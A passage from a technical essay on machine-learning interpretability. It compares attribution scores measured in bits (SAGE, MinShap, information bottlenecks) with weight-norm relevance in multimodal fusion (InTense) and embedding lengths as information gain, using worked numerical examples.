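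If the experimenter instead improves one of the five clues until it is always right, its score rises from 0.089 to 0.795 bits, and the total reaches the limit of 1 bit. The other four clues are as good as before, but their scores each fall from 0.089 to 0.051 bits. So a feature's score can rise with its own information, but part of that rise is taken from other features' scores. If all five clues are always right, each scores 0.2 bits.

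Scores are nearly proportional to information as long as the total is far below the limit. A clue that is right 51% of the time carries 0.00029 bits. A hundred such clues together carry about 0.028 bits, just 2% less than a hundred times as much, so each clue's score is barely lower than it would be alone.

### A straight line or a plateau from the same evidence

SAGE averages over many cases. Someone explaining a single prediction has to choose an output, and the choice determines the shape of the response curve.

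If all the 70% clues point to "yes", then by Bayes' rule each clue multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7/0.3. Each clue therefore adds the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.847, to the log-odds, no matter how many came before it. But the probability of "yes" starts at 0.5, so it can rise by at most 0.5 however many clues there are.

Any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike has to divide the change in output equally among the clues. If the output is the log-odds, each clue scores 0.847 however many there are, so the total grows in proportion to the number of clues. The total levels off when the output is the probability, and each clue's score shrinks towards zero as more are added. Going from five agreeing clues to ten doubles the log-odds but adds only 0.014 to the probability.

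Even when some clues disagree, the average log-odds in favour of the correct answer rise in a straight line with the number of clues. A correct clue adds 0.847 and a wrong one subtracts 0.847, so each clue adds 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339 on average.

The log-odds can therefore rise steadily while uncertainty about the answer falls at an uneven rate, and the probability can level off while the model is still responding to new evidence. But this comparison assumes an ideal classifier. In a real network the log-odds may flatten too, as Inception-v3's raw score did while a grey image turned into a photograph of a harvester.

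### Copies and partners

Exact copies of a clue overlap completely, so each scores lower than it would if the clues were independent and overlapped only partly. If *k* features are copies of one another and nothing else is informative, SAGE gives each of them 1/*k* of the total. Five copies of a 70% clue get 0.024 bits each, compared with 0.089 bits each for five independent 70% clues.

Leave-one-out scores, computed by ablating one feature at a time, are zero for every copy of a duplicated feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) notes that, under cross-entropy loss, a feature's leave-one-out score is its conditional mutual information with the target given all the other features.

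These results assume that the model accounts for the copies being duplicates. A model that treats five copies of a 70% clue as independent adds 0.847 to the log-odds for each one and reaches a probability of 0.986 instead of 0.7. The sum of its log-odds scores grows in proportion to the number of copies, although the input contains no new information. The same mistake lowers the sum of the SAGE scores to −0.85 bits, because the model is far too confident whenever the clue is wrong. Experiments that add copies to an input therefore test the model as well as the attribution method.

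Features can also provide more information together than separately. If the target is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two fair coin flips, the first flip to be revealed adds 0 bits and the second adds 1. Each flip comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a SAGE score of ½ bit. If only one flip were included at first, its score would be 0, and adding the other flip would raise it to ½ bit.

Partial information decomposition is a way of separating these effects. It is one of the tools covered by Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in models with several modalities. It divides the information that two features carry about a target into four parts: *R*, which both features provide; *U*₁ and *U*₂, which only one of them provides; and *S*, which is available only from the combination. The first feature alone provides *R* + *U*₁.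 Once the second is known, the first still adds *U*₁ + *S*. SAGE takes the average of the two:

φ₁ = U₁ + (R + S)/2.

Shared information and combined information thus enter the score in exactly the same way. Two copies of a coin flip and two flips combined by XOR get identical SAGE scores, although one copy could be thrown away at no cost and neither XOR partner could:

| Two features | Each one alone | Leave-one-out score | SAGE score | Total |
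|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different bits of a two-bit target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| XOR partners | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

Only the SAGE scores add up to the total in every row. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0 for the copies and 2 for the XOR partners, although the total is 1 in both cases.

The scores add up correctly for the full set of features, but not necessarily for smaller sets. Two of the five independent clues have SAGE scores that sum to 0.179 bits, but the pair carries 0.219 bits without the other three. Covert and colleagues tested this on real data by retraining models on thousands of random subsets of features and comparing each model's performance with the sum of its features' SAGE scores. The correlation was 0.99 for the bank data, which have 16 features, but only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. The other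 methods they tried did no better on the digits. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so how much a pixel contributes depends on which others are present.

### Whether a redundant feature deserves credit

SAGE gives a positive score to a feature that is useless once the others are known, if it would have been useful without them. Researchers disagree about whether such a feature should get a positive score.

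Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give the example of a chain in which each variable is a noisy version of the one before: X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y. The noise has the same variance, 1, at every step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ say nothing more about *Y*. With value measured as the reduction in squared error, the three features add the following amounts, depending on the order:

| Order | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
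|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Together, the two redundant features receive 39% of the total. If the noise is normally distributed, the same calculation can be done in bits. The total is then exactly 1 bit, and the features get 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72 (rounded), so the redundant pair's share falls to 28%.

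Zheng and Raskutti propose MinShap, which scores each feature by its minimum contribution instead of its average, leaving only X₃ with a positive score. This works if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition they call null monotonicity. XOR violates it because each flip adds no information alone but supplies all of it once the other is known. Both flips therefore score 0, so MinShap would discard them and lose all the information.

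MinShap is also meant for choosing features, not for measuring how much they contribute. When two features are exact copies, both minimums are again 0. In simulations with 20 features, 8 of them relevant, MinShap chose more consistently than the leave-one-out method. For a mostly linear target, the sets chosen in two runs overlapped by 98% on average with MinShap and 71% with leave-one-out.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues go further and require that redundant features get zero credit. Under their "minimal axiom", a feature should score zero if, and only if, it adds no information about the target once all the other features are known. They want to avoid false discoveries, where a scientist mistakes a positive score for evidence of a real effect. When they simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affected the target, SAGE gave the other a clearly positive score.

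SAGE with conditional sampling, the version that measures bits, fails the minimal axiom. SAGE with marginal sampling satisfies it under standard assumptions, because the best model ignores a redundant feature and marginal sampling gives credit only to features the model uses.

Under the axiom, two exact copies of a feature would both have to score zero, because each is redundant given the other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, so duplicates have to be removed first.

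Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to the scores that copied features get for the opposite reason. If the target depends strongly on one feature and the data contain many copies of it, the feature's leave-one-out score is zero and its Shapley value is close to zero. They argue that both scores could mislead people into thinking the feature doesn't matter. They want scores that don't depend on how features are correlated, and in a linear model they would use the squared coefficient.

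Their preferred measure divides the leave-one-out score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model, this equals the feature's squared coefficient, however strongly the features are correlated. The exception is a feature that exactly copies another, where the measure becomes zero divided by zero. They also warn that removing the effect of correlation entirely introduces other biases.

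There are also reasons to give redundant features credit. Covert and colleagues mention a model that uses zip code but not race. Marginal sampling may give race a score of zero, even though the model's predictions vary with it. Conditional sampling would reveal the connection.

Much of the disagreement is about purpose, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues partly concede. In their house-price example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. This overlap should lower both scores if the goal is to measure what each feature uniquely contributes, but not if the goal is to find useful predictors. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single score can show both whether a feature is informative alone and whether it is informative given the rest. In the chain, for example, X₂ carries 0.5 bits alone and none once X₃ is known, and its SAGE score of 0.22 bits matches neither value.

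The two positions differ on how scores respond to added information. If an experimenter makes X₂ a more accurate measurement of X₁ but leaves the rest of the chain's relationship to *Y* unchanged, a score that follows the minimal axiom stays at zero because X₃ still makes X₂ redundant, whereas a SAGE score can change.

### Bits from an information bottleneck

Some methods report bits that have little to do with the entropy of the target. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, score the regions of an image by adding noise inside a trained network. They take the activations *R* of one layer and replace them with

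Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the activations. Each position in the layer has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the signal passes through intact, and at λ = 0 only noise is left.

For each image, an optimiser then looks for values of λ that let through as little information as possible while keeping the prediction correct. It minimises the cross-entropy loss plus an information term multiplied by β, which sets the strength of the penalty. A region's score is the amount of information that still gets through there. In a picture of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero.

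These bits measure how much information the noisy layer *Z* preserves about the original activations *R*, not how much a region provides about the label. For ResNet-50, the information term averaged 0.098 per activation at the paper's preferred setting. The layer has about 400,000 activations, so the total is tens of thousands of bits. The label of an ImageNet photograph, one of 1,000 classes, carries at most 10 bits.

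The number of bits also depends on β, so it isn't a fixed property of the image. When Schulz and colleagues made β ten times larger, the average fell from 0.098 to 0.019 per activation. Any such method needs some noise. Wen and colleagues explain that a network without randomness can preserve an infinite amount of information about a continuous input, so there would be no finite number to report.

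More bits don't imply better predictions. Before the optimisation, with almost no noise, the average was 2.5 bits per activation and ResNet-50's accuracy was 76%. At 0.098 bits, accuracy was 98%, because the optimiser uses the correct label and can block evidence for other answers. At 0.019 bits, accuracy dropped to 43%, because the noise also removed evidence for the correct answer.

The method guarantees that the network can make its prediction without a region that scores zero, because Schulz and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the information that gets through. It is also good at finding objects. For ResNet-50, 62% of the top-scoring pixels lay inside the box around the object, compared with 37% for Integrated Gradients.

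But a region may be informative even if the network can do without it. If a photograph contains two monkeys, either might be enough for the correct label, and Schulz and colleagues note that their method may then discard some of the evidence. One monkey could get a high score and the other a score near zero, although both carry the same information about the label. If the two were exact copies, SAGE would divide the credit equally between them, and a leave-one-out method would score both at zero.

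## Weight norms as relevance scores, and what would make them grow

Unlike scores in bits, the length of a weight vector has no upper limit. Some methods use this length to score whole modalities, assuming that training gives larger weights to inputs that help more with the prediction. Computing these scores requires only the trained weights, not another run of the model with a feature removed.

### From kernels to fusion layers

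The idea comes from multiple kernel learning, a way of combining several data sources in one classifier. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are. To classify proteins, a biologist might use one kernel that compares their sequences and another that compares their evolutionary histories. Multiple kernel learning adds the kernels together, each with its own weight θₘ, and learns these weights along with the classifier. People then take a large θₘ to mean that the source is useful.

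The kernel weights θ need a limit because training penalises the classifier's other weights for being large, and without a limit it could reduce that penalty by increasing θ. Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues (2010), in *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning*, use the limit Σ θₘᵖ ≤ 1, where the researcher chooses *p*. At *p* = 1 the weights add up to at most 1, and many end up at zero. Larger values of *p* spread the weight more evenly.

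The choice of *p* can affect a source's weight as much as the source's information does. Kloft and colleagues used five kernels to search DNA for the places where genes start. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Used alone, the kernels reached 0.89, 0.86, 0.84, 0.74 and 0.55. With *p* = 1, the classifier concentrated its weight on the best kernel. With *p* = 2, it spread the weight over all five and predicted better, so the kernels neglected with *p* = 1 were informative.

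In another of their tests, on predicting functional links between yeast enzymes, the best classifier gave three data sources exactly equal weights. It reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for *p* = 1. But the sources were not equally informative, since used separately they gave AUCs of 0.72, 0.58 and 0.73.

In 2024 Varshneya and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in Interpretable Tensor Fusion, or InTense. In its simpler form, which they call Multiple Neural Learning, each modality *m* has a subnetwork that turns the input into a list of numbers, the representation fₘ(x). A fusion layer multiplies each representation by a weight vector wₘ and adds up the results. The representations change during training along with the weights, whereas kernel learning uses similarity functions that the researcher fixes in advance.

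Training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(Σₘ √βₘ ⟨wₘ, fₘ(xᵢ)⟩ + b, yᵢ) + Λ Σₘ ‖wₘ‖² + Λ × (the sum of the subnetworks' squared weights),

with every βₘ ≥ 0 and Σ βₘᵖ ≤ 1. The first term is the loss ℓ, which measures how badly the network predicts the label yᵢ of each example, and *b* is a constant. The other terms are regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength is Λ. The relevance of modality *m* is βₘ.

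Theorem 1 of the paper shows that nobody has to train β directly. The argument is short:

1. Replace √βₘ wₘ by a single vector vₘ. The predictions now depend only on the vectors vₘ, and the fusion layer's penalty becomes Λ Σ ‖vₘ‖²/βₘ.
2. Hold these vectors fixed and look for the β with the smallest penalty. With *p* = 1, moving a little relevance from one modality to another must not lower the penalty, so ‖vₘ‖²/βₘ² must be the same for all modalities. Each βₘ is therefore proportional to ‖vₘ‖.
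3. Put this β back into the penalty, which becomes Λ(Σ ‖vₘ‖)². The network can train with that penalty, and β follows from the finished weights.

For any *p* the formula is

βₘ = ‖vₘ‖^(2/(p+1)) / (Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖^(2p/(p+1)))^(1/p).

The theorem shows that the two training problems are equivalent and that the formula gives the best β for the weights, but it doesn't establish how informative a modality is. Kloft and colleagues had already proved the formula for kernels with *p* > 1, and their version holds for any fixed weights that aren't all zero, including suboptimal ones. The formula would therefore produce relevance scores for a network with random weights, just as it does for a trained one. In effect, the theorem defines relevance in terms of weight norms, and a link between those norms and information needs separate support.

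### A fixed total

Varshneya and colleagues set *p* to 1 in all their experiments. The formula then reduces to each norm's share of the sum of the norms, so the scores add up to 1. If one of two modalities keeps a norm of 1 while the other's norm grows, the scores change as follows:

| Norm of the growing modality | Its score, *p* = 1 | The other's score, *p* = 1 | Its score, *p* = 2 | The other's score, *p* = 2 |
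|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

Doubling the norm adds 0.17 to the score the first time and 0.13 the second time. The score levels off as the norm keeps growing because it is a share and can't exceed 1. If both norms double, neither score changes. At *p* = 2 the squares of the scores add up to 1, and the same fourfold increase in the norm raises the score by less. As *p* grows, the exponent 2/(p+1) approaches zero, so all the scores approach 1 whatever the norms are.

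The paper also uses the name "relevance score" for √β, the factor that multiplies a modality's contribution in the original objective. By that definition, the growing modality would score 0.71, 0.82 and 0.89 at *p* = 1. The single-modality scores Varshneya and colleagues report add up to about 1 on each data set, which fits β. The norms themselves, before the formula turns them into shares, are a better test of whether relevance grows with information.

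### When a larger norm would mean more information

Even an unscaled norm grows with information only if the network and its training meet several conditions. First, the size of a weight depends on the size of the numbers it multiplies. If a subnetwork's outputs become ten times larger, weights ten times smaller give the same predictions. If two modalities had each scored 0.50, the one with the larger outputs would then score 0.09 and the other 0.91. The regularisation penalty also favours sources with large values because they need only small weights, as Kloft and colleagues explain for kernels.

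InTense therefore rescales the representations with vector-wise batch normalisation. For each small batch of training examples, it subtracts the average representation and divides by the root-mean-square distance from that average, so that every modality's representation has the same overall spread. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each number separately and then applies a scale that the network learns, which would undo the comparison. Varshneya and colleagues report that the scores could be misleading without proper normalisation, especially when a modality had large activations.

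The same difficulty arises in shrinking language models, where the simplest method deletes the smallest weights. *Wanda++* (2025) explains that this method assumes inputs of similar size, which is often not the case in large language models. An earlier method, Wanda, therefore multiplies each weight by the norm of the activations it receives.

Even when the overall spread is normalised, the weight norm depends on how a subnetwork arranges its information. The clues from the previous section are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If each clue is coded as +1 or −1, its ideal weight is its log-odds, 0.847. If the text contains four clues and the subnetwork represents them separately, the normalised weight vector has a norm of 4 × 0.847 = 3.39. If the subnetwork first adds the four clues into one number, the norm is 2.06. The two networks make identical predictions, but when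 the text is paired with a soundtrack containing one clue, the text's score is 0.80 in the first network and 0.71 in the second.

In the first network, the norm grows in exact proportion to the number of clues, but the information grows more slowly. Four clues carry 0.381 bits, about 3.2 times the 0.119 bits that one clue carries.

For weight norms to grow with information, the modalities' effects must also be additive. This holds for independent clues to a yes-or-no question, because their log-odds add. If the target is the XOR of two features, no weighted sum of them helps predict it, so both weights can be zero even though the two features together determine the answer. InTense has separate scores for such combinations.

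Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose two modalities have identical representations and the best total weight is 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 1 and 0 all give the same predictions. At *p* = 1 the fusion-layer penalty is also the same, because it depends only on the sum of the norms. How the score is split between the two modalities then depends on chance in training. With *p* above 1, the even split has the smallest penalty, so both get the same score.

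Suppressors get large weights as well. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which one feature contains a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and another contains only the noise, x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly, with weights of 1 and −1. The second feature carries no information about the signal by itself, yet its weight has the same magnitude as the first one's.

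Standardising the features changes the numbers a little. If the signal and the noise are independent and both have variance 1, the weights become 1.41 and 1, and the scores 0.59 and 0.41. Suppose the noise's standard deviation then triples. If both are normally distributed, the information the first feature alone gives about the signal drops from 0.50 to 0.08 bits. Its weight nevertheless rises from 1.41 to 3.16, because the model must scale the smaller signal back up.

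Regularisation can distort the scores too. Suppose two independent, standardised features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with a standardised target, and a linear model minimises average squared error plus Λ times the square of the sum of the two weight norms, as in InTense with *p* = 1. Without the penalty, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2 and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both weights, which reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion. At Λ = 0.25 the scores are 0.88 and 0.12, and at Λ = 0.5 they are 1 and 0, although the second feature is as informative as before. Its score would stay at zero until its correlation rose above a threshold.

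The final condition is that training finds good weights for every modality, which often doesn't happen when a network trains on several at once. In *AIM* (2025), sound, the stronger modality, performed about as well after joint training as when trained alone, but video performed much worse. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) measured the imbalance in bits. During plain joint training on sound and video, sound provided about 2 bits of unique information, while video's unique information stayed near zero.

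*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) traces the imbalance to the shared loss. All the subnetworks learn from the same error signal, and the modality with the strongest features dominates it, so the others get only weak updates. A small norm for video could then mean that the video subnetwork got weak updates, even if the video was informative.

More data doesn't necessarily make the learned weights accurate. Kloft and colleagues simulated two classes with 50 features and varied how many were informative. With 800 training examples instead of 50, the classifiers made far fewer errors, but the learned kernel weights were still relatively far from the true ones.

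### Interactions that absorb simpler effects

To score interactions, InTense multiplies every number in one modality's representation by every number in another's (a tensor product). It treats the resulting table of products as an additional modality with its own weights and β. Theorem 1 applies unchanged to these additional modalities.

But the interactions then receive relevance that belongs to single modalities. Varshneya and colleagues call this higher-order interaction bias and illustrate it with two representations that each contain a constant 1, u = (1, u₂, u₃) and v = (1, v₂, v₃). The table of their products contains u₂ × 1 and 1 × v₂. A model can therefore compute the sum u₂ + v₂ entirely from the "interaction", even though the sum involves no interaction between the modalities.

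This even lowers the penalty. Two separate modalities with a weight of 1 each have norms that sum to 2, so the penalty is 4Λ. If both weights belong to the interaction, they form one vector with norm √2, and the penalty is only 2Λ. The interaction would then score 1 and the single modalities 0. Representations usually have spare dimensions, so a network can easily use one as the constant.

For two modalities, the remedy is to normalise each representation before multiplying and to normalise the product afterwards. Subtracting the average turns any constant into zero, so the table no longer contains a copy of either modality.

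With three modalities, the product of centred representations can still reduce to one of them. Suppose the second and third representations, f₂ and f₃, are the same random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the first, f₁. Both average zero, so centring doesn't change them, but their product is always 1, so f₁f₂f₃ equals f₁. InTense's full correction, iterative batch normalisation, also subtracts terms such as f₁ times the average of f₂f₃. Here that term equals f₁, so the corrected interaction is zero.

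Theorem 2, which concerns this correction, proves that within an interaction, the factor that multiplies any smaller group of modalities averages zero. Varshneya and colleagues conclude from this that a higher-order interaction cannot learn a linear combination of lower-order ones.

The theorem alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because a factor can average zero and still vary together with the modality it multiplies. Suppose the text and the sound both indicate whether a keyword occurs, and it occurs in a third of the clips. After centring, each representation is 2 when the keyword occurs and −1 when it doesn't. Their product is 4 or 1, with an average of 2. Subtracting that average gives 2 or −1 again, so the interaction satisfies Theorem 2 but duplicates a single modality.

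The example depends on redundancy between the modalities. If two modalities are independent, the corrected interaction is uncorrelated with each of them, and it can't replace either one in a weighted sum. The correction is therefore safest when modalities share little information, which is rarely true of the words and sound in a film clip.

Neither theorem involves the labels' entropy or mutual information, and neither shows that a more informative modality gets a larger norm. Varshneya and colleagues test that in experiments, mainly on synthetic letter sequences in which they control how often each modality contains a clue. On four real data sets, they also compare the scores with the accuracy of models trained on a single modality. Text has both the highest accuracy and the highest score on all four.

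The sizes of the scores matched accuracy less well. On UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset of clips from talks, text alone was right 58.3% of the time, sound 57.2% and video 57.3%. Their scores were 0.77, 0.15 and 0.07 respectively. Text was only about one percentage point more accurate than the others, but its score was at least five times as large. Sound scored twice as much as video despite being slightly less accurate. A *p* of 1, which tends to concentrate weight on the best modality, may explain part of this. The comparison also can't show what the other modalities add once the text is known.

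Later methods pursue the same goal in other ways. *I2MoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a network, called experts, for different kinds of interaction and learns how much weight to give each expert. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) applies partial information decomposition to a trained model's internal representations instead of using weights, so the result doesn't depend on the lengths of weight vectors.

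### Regression: the weight stops and the information doesn't

The norm and the information can grow at very different rates even when all the conditions hold: one feature on a standard scale, no redundancy, no penalty, and a model that has reached the optimum. Two simple cases show this. They are worked out here from standard formulas, not taken from the InTense paper.

The first is linear regression with one feature, where the feature and the target are normally distributed and standardised to variance 1. The best weight equals their correlation ρ. The feature explains ρ² of the target's variance and leaves 1 − ρ² as noise. For a normally distributed signal of variance *P* in noise of variance *t*, *Mutual Information Estimation via Score-to-Fisher Bridge for Nonlinear Gaussian Noise Channels* (2025) gives the mutual information as ½ log(1 + *P*/*t*). Setting *P* = ρ² and *t* = 1 − ρ² gives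 −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

| Weight (equals the correlation) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 |
| 0.999 | 4.48 |

From the second row to the third, the weight rises by 10% while the information more than doubles. The weight cannot exceed 1, but the information has no limit, because a continuous target always has finer detail left to predict. A researcher who plotted the norm would see the scores level off even though the model uses everything the feature provides.

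The units of the target also affect how much the weight grows. In the regression from the previous section, Y = βX + noise, where β is the slope and not a relevance score, raising the slope from 1 to 4 roughly quadrupled the information. With an unstandardised target, the weight is the slope itself, so it also quadruples. With a standardised target, the weight rises only from 0.71 to 0.97. Both versions use the same data and predict equally well.

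### Classification: the information stops and the weight doesn't

The second case is logistic regression with two equally common classes. The feature *x* is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with mean μ in the first and −μ in the second. Increasing μ moves the classes apart and makes the feature more informative. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the first class are 2μx. Across both classes, the feature's variance is 1 + μ², so the best weight on the standardised feature is 2μ√(1 + μ²).

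A radio receiver that has to tell two signal levels apart in noise faces the same problem. *Ergodic Mutual Information for Generalized Fadings* (2019) gives the mutual information as an integral, which the table uses, and approximates it as 1 − exp(−0.65μ²). The table's last column gives the relevance score at *p* = 1 alongside a second modality that stays at μ = 1, assuming the two features are independent within each class.

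| μ | Best possible accuracy | Mutual information (bits) | Weight | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.49 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.91 | 8.9 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 19.0 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 1.00 | 33.0 | 0.92 |

This is the opposite of the regression result. Between μ = 2 and μ = 4, the information rises by less than 0.1 bits, since the label holds only 1 bit, but the weight almost quadruples. The weight grows with the model's confidence, which can keep increasing after the answer is practically certain. Even the relevance score, which can't exceed 1, rises from 0.76 to 0.92 over this range.

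With a finite training set, the weight may have no best value. At μ = 4, a set of 1,000 examples has about a 97% chance of containing none on the wrong side of zero, and if it contains none, a larger weight always lowers the training loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for unregularised logistic regression on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the separator with the widest margin between the classes. This convergence is very slow. Meanwhile the norm goes to infinity, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in its version of the theorem. The norm at the end of training therefore depends partly on how long training lasted.

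Shares are more stable here because they depend only on the direction of the weights. But they needn't match the features' information, because the widest margin depends on the examples closest to the boundary, while mutual information averages over all examples.

A penalty keeps the weight finite and again changes the shape of the curve. If training adds 0.05 times the squared weight to the average loss per example, the best weight at μ = 1 falls from 2.83 to 1.17. As μ increases further, the weight approaches 1.63 instead of growing without limit. Varshneya and colleagues also set Λ to 0.05, but their objective, as written, adds the penalty to the loss summed over all examples, so the penalty would have far less effect. With the stronger penalty, a response curve for this feature would level off as the information does, but at a height that depends on Λ.

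## Lengths of internal vectors as measures of information

Language models have a vector for every word, and researchers often take a long vector as a sign that the word is informative. This has a mathematical basis for some of these vectors, whose squared length approximates an amount of information under certain conditions. The rest of the evidence is mostly correlational.

### Why a longer vector can mean more information

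Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns by predicting which words occur near each other. They define a word's information gain as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of words near it and the distribution of words in the whole text:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′ | w) log [p(w′ | w) / p(w′)].

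In their data, "the" has an information gain of 0.04, because almost any word can occur near it. "Dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, has a gain of 10.31. Both figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The average information gain, weighted by how often each word occurs, is the mutual information between a word and its neighbour.

The model gives each word a vector *u* and each possible neighbour w′ a vector v_w′. The probability of a neighbour is

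p(w′ | u) = q(w′) exp(⟨u, v_w′⟩ − ψ(u)),

where *q* is a fixed distribution and ψ(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Distributions of this form are an exponential family. The softmax layer at the end of a language model has the same form. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The first derivative of ψ at *u*, written η(u), is the average neighbour vector under p(· | u). The second derivative, G(u), is the covariance of the neighbour vectors.
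2. The divergence between the distributions for two vectors is therefore KL = ⟨u₁ − u₂, η(u₁)⟩ − ψ(u₁) + ψ(u₂).
3. Expand ψ(u₂) around u₁ and keep terms up to the second order. The constant and first-order terms cancel, which leaves 2KL ≈ (u₁ − u₂)ᵀ G (u₁ − u₂).
4. Let u₁ be the vector of the word *w*, and let u₂ be u₀, the vector that reproduces the overall word distribution. Replace u₀ by the average embedding ū, and define the centred, whitened embedding ũ = G^½(u − ū). Then 2KL(w) ≈ ‖ũ‖².

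Knowing the word *w* raises the log-probability of some neighbours and lowers that of others. If ū equals u₀, the length of ũ is the standard deviation of those changes, so a word with a long vector changes the predictions a lot.

The result is a theorem about an approximation and needs several assumptions. The model must fit the data, and some vector u₀ must reproduce the overall word distribution. The word's own distribution must also be close to the overall one, because step 3 drops the higher-order terms. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) writes the divergence between two softmax outputs as an infinite series. The first term is half the variance of the score changes, which corresponds to the squared length, and the second depends on how skewed the changes are. Finally, replacing u₀ with ū requires the vectors to have many roughly independent components.

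### Tests on words

Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional embeddings on text8, an English corpus of 17 million words. They fitted a straight line to the squared embedding lengths and information gains of the 1,820 words that occur more than 1,000 times. Even without centring or whitening, the line explained 83% of the variance (R² = 0.831). Two other measures of a word's information, its rarity and the entropy of its neighbours, each gave an R² of only about 0.4.

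The theory also predicts that the line has a slope of 1 after the transformation. The slope was 0.909 when Oyama and colleagues estimated u₀ from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and", and 1.384 when they used the average embedding. For raw embeddings it was 0.048. Raw lengths can therefore compare words within one set of embeddings, but they don't give the amount of information in nats.

Word frequency complicates the comparison. A word that occurs ten times has only about 200 neighbours in the corpus, so their distribution would differ from the overall one by chance alone. To estimate this error, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus ten times, which destroys any association between neighbours, and subtracted each word's average information gain across the shuffled versions from its original value. Retraining embeddings on shuffled text would have taken too long, so for the squared lengths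 they subtracted the third percentile among words of similar frequency.

The correction made both measures better at picking out proper nouns, which tend to occur in fewer contexts. The AUC for distinguishing proper nouns from verbs rose from 0.651 to 0.826 with information gain and from 0.656 to 0.842 with squared length.

The correction made even more difference when the task was to tell a general word, such as "cat", from a more specific one, such as "munchkin". Oyama and colleagues predicted that the general word would have the smaller value. Uncorrected squared lengths mostly reflected word frequency, so when the general word was the rarer of the two, they were right only 25% of the time, far below chance. Corrected squared lengths were right for 62% of these pairs.

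The straight line also depends on the amount of training. On a Wikipedia corpus of 2.4 billion words, it appeared after 100 passes through the text but not after 10, when words that occurred fewer than 100 times had vectors that were too short. A word's vector can thus get longer during training even though the word's information gain in the corpus is constant.

### The same theorem in language models

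In a language model, the vector *u* is the final activation at a given position, and it determines the probabilities of the next word (or of a hidden word, in models like BERT). The information gain is then the divergence between those probabilities and the average prediction. The algebra is the same, but the fit was much worse when Oyama and colleagues tested four language models on 2,000 sentences:

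| Model | R² with raw vectors | R² with whitened vectors |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Whitening should improve the fit, but it worsened it for BERT and RoBERTa. Oyama and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an approximate linear relationship appears to hold. They also report cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.98, but these are weak evidence because two nonnegative quantities tend to have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated.

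One likely reason for the poor fit is that language models often make confident predictions. The approximation holds only for predictions close to the average prediction, and a prediction that gives one word a probability of 0.99 is very far from it.

### How length grows as evidence accumulates

Oyama and colleagues compare different words rather than adding evidence to an input. Their formula still has consequences for adding evidence, although the steps that follow are not in their paper.

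Suppose an input contains *k* clues that are independent once the answer is known. Each clue then adds its own vector to *u*, just as each 70% clue added 0.847 to the log-odds. If every clue's whitened vector has length *a*, the squared length of the sum is

‖x₁ + … + x_k‖² = ka² + 2 Σ ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of clues.

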